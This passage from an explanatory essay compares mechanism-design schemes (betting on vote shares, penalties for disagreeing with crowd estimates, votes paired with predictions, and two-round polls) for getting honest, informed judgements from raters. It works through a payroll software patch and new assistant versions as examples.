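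They also did not try to find the lowest stakes that would work. For convenience, their proof sets δ at 1/√n and λ at n⁷, where n is the number of voters. With 101 voters, one randomly chosen person would decide about 10% of the time, and the stakes would be roughly 107 trillion times what the decision is worth to each voter.

### Penalising reports that differ from the crowd's

Majority-rule-with-betting assumes that each voter can fully learn her own value. Pakzad-Hurson (2018), in *Crowdsourcing and optimal market design*, assumes only that each person has a noisy observation of something that is the same for everybody, such as the quality of a job candidate. The designer takes four steps:

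1. Ask each person to report what she observed about every object.
2. Compare the pattern of reports on each object with the pattern that each possible quality would produce, and choose the quality that fits.
3. Treat these estimates as facts, and run an ordinary mechanism designed for people who know everything.
4. Charge each person a fixed penalty every time one of her reports differs from the estimate.

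The payroll raters from the discussion of the Bayesian truth serum report "sound" for 95% of sound patches and 70% of faulty ones, so the second step would put the dividing line halfway between, at 82.5%. If 72% of raters called a patch sound, a majority vote would accept it, but the designer would correctly classify it as faulty. To set the dividing line, the designer has to know how reliable the raters' tests are, or at least a bound on their reliability.

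If I people each judge N objects, the probability that the designer misjudges any of them is at most

2N × e^(−2Iε²)

where ε is half the largest gap between the report patterns of the two most similar qualities. In an example with 100 firms whose observations are 77% accurate, ε is 0.27. The probability of misjudging a particular candidate is then less than one in a million, and the probability of misjudging any of 1,000 candidates is less than one in 1,000. The crowd can grow much more slowly than the list of objects, because squaring the number of objects only requires about twice as many people.

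The estimates are this good only if people report honestly, and they may want to sway the result. The penalty that prevents this is

D × p / [β − (β + 1)p], with p = 2e^(−2Iδ²)

D is the most anyone could gain from a different result, and p is an upper limit on the chance that one person's report changes an estimate. β measures how much more likely an honest report is to be right than the next best one, and δ here is ε − 1/I. As the crowd grows, each person's influence shrinks so quickly that a tiny penalty outweighs it. If a firm could gain up to $10 million by swaying the result, Pakzad-Hurson puts the necessary penalty at roughly $1. The formula gives about $50 for the same example, which is still very small.

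Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. If the number of objects grows more slowly than e^(2Iδ²)/I, total penalties shrink to zero even in the worst case, where everyone is wrong about everything. According to the abstract of the 2022 version, *Crowdsourcing and Optimal Market Design*, no other mechanism can meaningfully improve on this one.

Like payment for plain agreement, the penalty can cause dishonesty when faults are rare. If only one patch in ten were faulty, a payroll rater who found a fault would be only 40% sure that it was real and would do better to say "sound". Pakzad-Hurson's solution is to merge the answers that people would never give because they fear a penalty. That works if at least two answers remain, but in this example only "sound" would be left.

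Pakzad-Hurson also considers people for whom accuracy is costly. With a fixed number of objects and two equally likely qualities, the total cost can shrink to zero only if the first three derivatives of the cost of accuracy are zero at the point where a person knows nothing. This means a faint clue must cost almost nothing to get, so that a large crowd can reach the right answer with each person learning very little. The payroll patches don't meet this condition if a rater learns nothing useful until she has spent twenty minutes running the code.

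Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone reporting the opposite of what they saw. Pakzad-Hurson's mechanism can stop groups from lying together, but only if a small share of people will tell the truth whenever the designer asks them to.

### Votes with a prediction attached

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, use no payments at all. Their voters care about the decision, and each has a noisy observation of a fact that matters to some of them. In their main example, members of a university department decide whether to hire someone. Adapted to a patch, their questionnaire would ask:

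1. Do you definitely want to accept the patch, or definitely want to reject it? If neither, has testing it made you more inclined to accept it than before, or less?
2. If you have no definite view, what percentage of voters do you expect to give one of the two favourable answers?

If more than half of the voters are definite about the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the designer finds the median prediction, counting definite accepters as predicting 0% and definite rejecters as predicting 100%, and accepts the patch if the share of favourable answers is above that median. Definite accepters want the threshold as low as possible, and the rule already counts them as predicting 0%, so they can't gain by pretending to be open-minded.

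Suppose that 20 of 101 payroll raters always want to accept, 10 always want to reject, and 71 go by the facts. The median prediction is about 84%. On average, 69% of answers are favourable if the patch is faulty and 87% if it is sound. The rule is right about 95% of the time, while a majority vote would accept every patch and be right 80% of the time.

Schoenebeck and Tao prove that the probability of a wrong decision falls exponentially with the number of voters, and that no group can gain more than a tiny amount by lying together. Their general bound is very conservative, and guarantees 99% accuracy in this example only with more than 20,000 raters. They also assume that everyone knows how many voters have a fixed preference. They prove that without this knowledge, no mechanism that treats voters alike can always be reliable, because voters who always favour accepting could pose as open-minded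 voters whose tests went well.

In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) worry that voters may not trust such a complicated scheme, so they propose a simple poll followed by a binding vote. In the poll, open-minded voters report what they found. They then vote for what they prefer given the poll's result. Suppose about 5% of payroll raters would report a fault in a sound patch. If 30% reported one in the poll, even raters who had found nothing would vote to reject the patch.

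They prove that any equilibrium in which no group can gain by acting together is very likely to produce the decision an informed majority would make. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) has a similar result for a single vote, but voters may need complicated strategies to achieve it. In simulations with AI voters whose observations leaned one way, a reasoning model reached the right decision more often with the poll than without it.

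Neither scheme gives people a new reason to investigate, and both rely on voters caring about the decision, but raters at a labelling firm have little reason to care. Both also assume that the same facts shift everyone's preferences in the same direction, whereas a new version of an assistant that gives longer explanations might please beginners and annoy experts. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) shows that when voters react in opposite ways and the majority is too small, a majority vote has no equilibrium that withstands groups of voters changing their votes together. In one example, such an equilibrium requires a majority of more than five-sixths of voters.

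The three main schemes therefore suit different decisions:

| | Camara and colleagues | Pakzad-Hurson | Schoenebeck and Tao |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person must be able to learn | Her own value, exactly | A noisy clue | A noisy clue |
| What people learn about | Their own preferences, which may be related | Qualities that are the same for everyone | One fact that is the same for everyone |
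| Extra reason to investigate | The bet | The penalty | None |
| Equilibria covered by the guarantee | Near-ideal in at least one, with a minimum standard in all | The honest one | The honest one |

Noisy clues from several raters can settle whether a patch pays people correctly, because the answer is the same for everyone. Whether users will like a new assistant depends much more on their individual needs.

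### Dividing a patch among raters

Suppose 15 raters examine patch A. Five run it to see whether it pays people correctly, five look for security holes, and five judge whether other programmers could easily read it. The patch is secure and readable but underpays people. Each rater is right about the property she checks 90% of the time, and the raters' mistakes are independent.

If all 15 vote on the whole patch, each going by what she has seen, they will accept it about 95% of the time. The five who ran it will mostly vote to reject it, but the ten who looked at other properties will usually have found nothing wrong. If the developer instead takes a majority vote on each property and rejects any patch that fails on pay or security, the five who ran it will catch the fault 99% of the time, without any of the 15 having to understand the whole patch.

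The developer still has to decide how to combine the results. It could treat correct pay and security as requirements, then use readability to choose between patches that meet both. This is a judgement about what matters, and the raters' reports on each property don't settle it.

The developer could add Pakzad-Hurson's penalty for disagreeing with the other raters of the same property. With five raters per property, the formula gives no usable figure. With 20 raters, and 80% of patches sound, the penalty would be about 4% of the most a rater could gain by changing the result. That would keep her honest but might not get her to run the patch. If the others all run it, she will agree with their estimate about 80% of the time by answering "sound" without running it, and about 90% of the time by running it too, so the penalty would have to be at least £40 to make the £4 test worthwhile.

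All of this fails if the raters who run the patch share a blind spot. If none of them tries an amount ending in half a penny, they will all report that the patch is sound, however many there are. If one rater tries £2.675 and reports the missing penny, she will pay the £40 penalty and the others will pay nothing. Pakzad-Hurson acknowledges that the results may not hold when people's observations are perfectly correlated. Betting on the vote share wouldn't help either, because everyone could correctly forecast a unanimous vote without finding the fault.

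Raters can also miss a fault that none of the properties covers. For example, the patch might write every employee's salary to a log file that anyone at the firm can open. The raters who run it see that it calculates pay correctly, the readability raters like the detailed log, and the security raters check only who can log in to the program. The developer could reduce this risk by asking one rater to look for problems that the list of properties leaves out.

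For the half-penny fault, the developer could give some raters a list of awkward amounts to try, or plant a rounding fault in another patch. If nobody finds the planted fault, the raters' agreement that patch A works is no evidence that it rounds half-pennies correctly.
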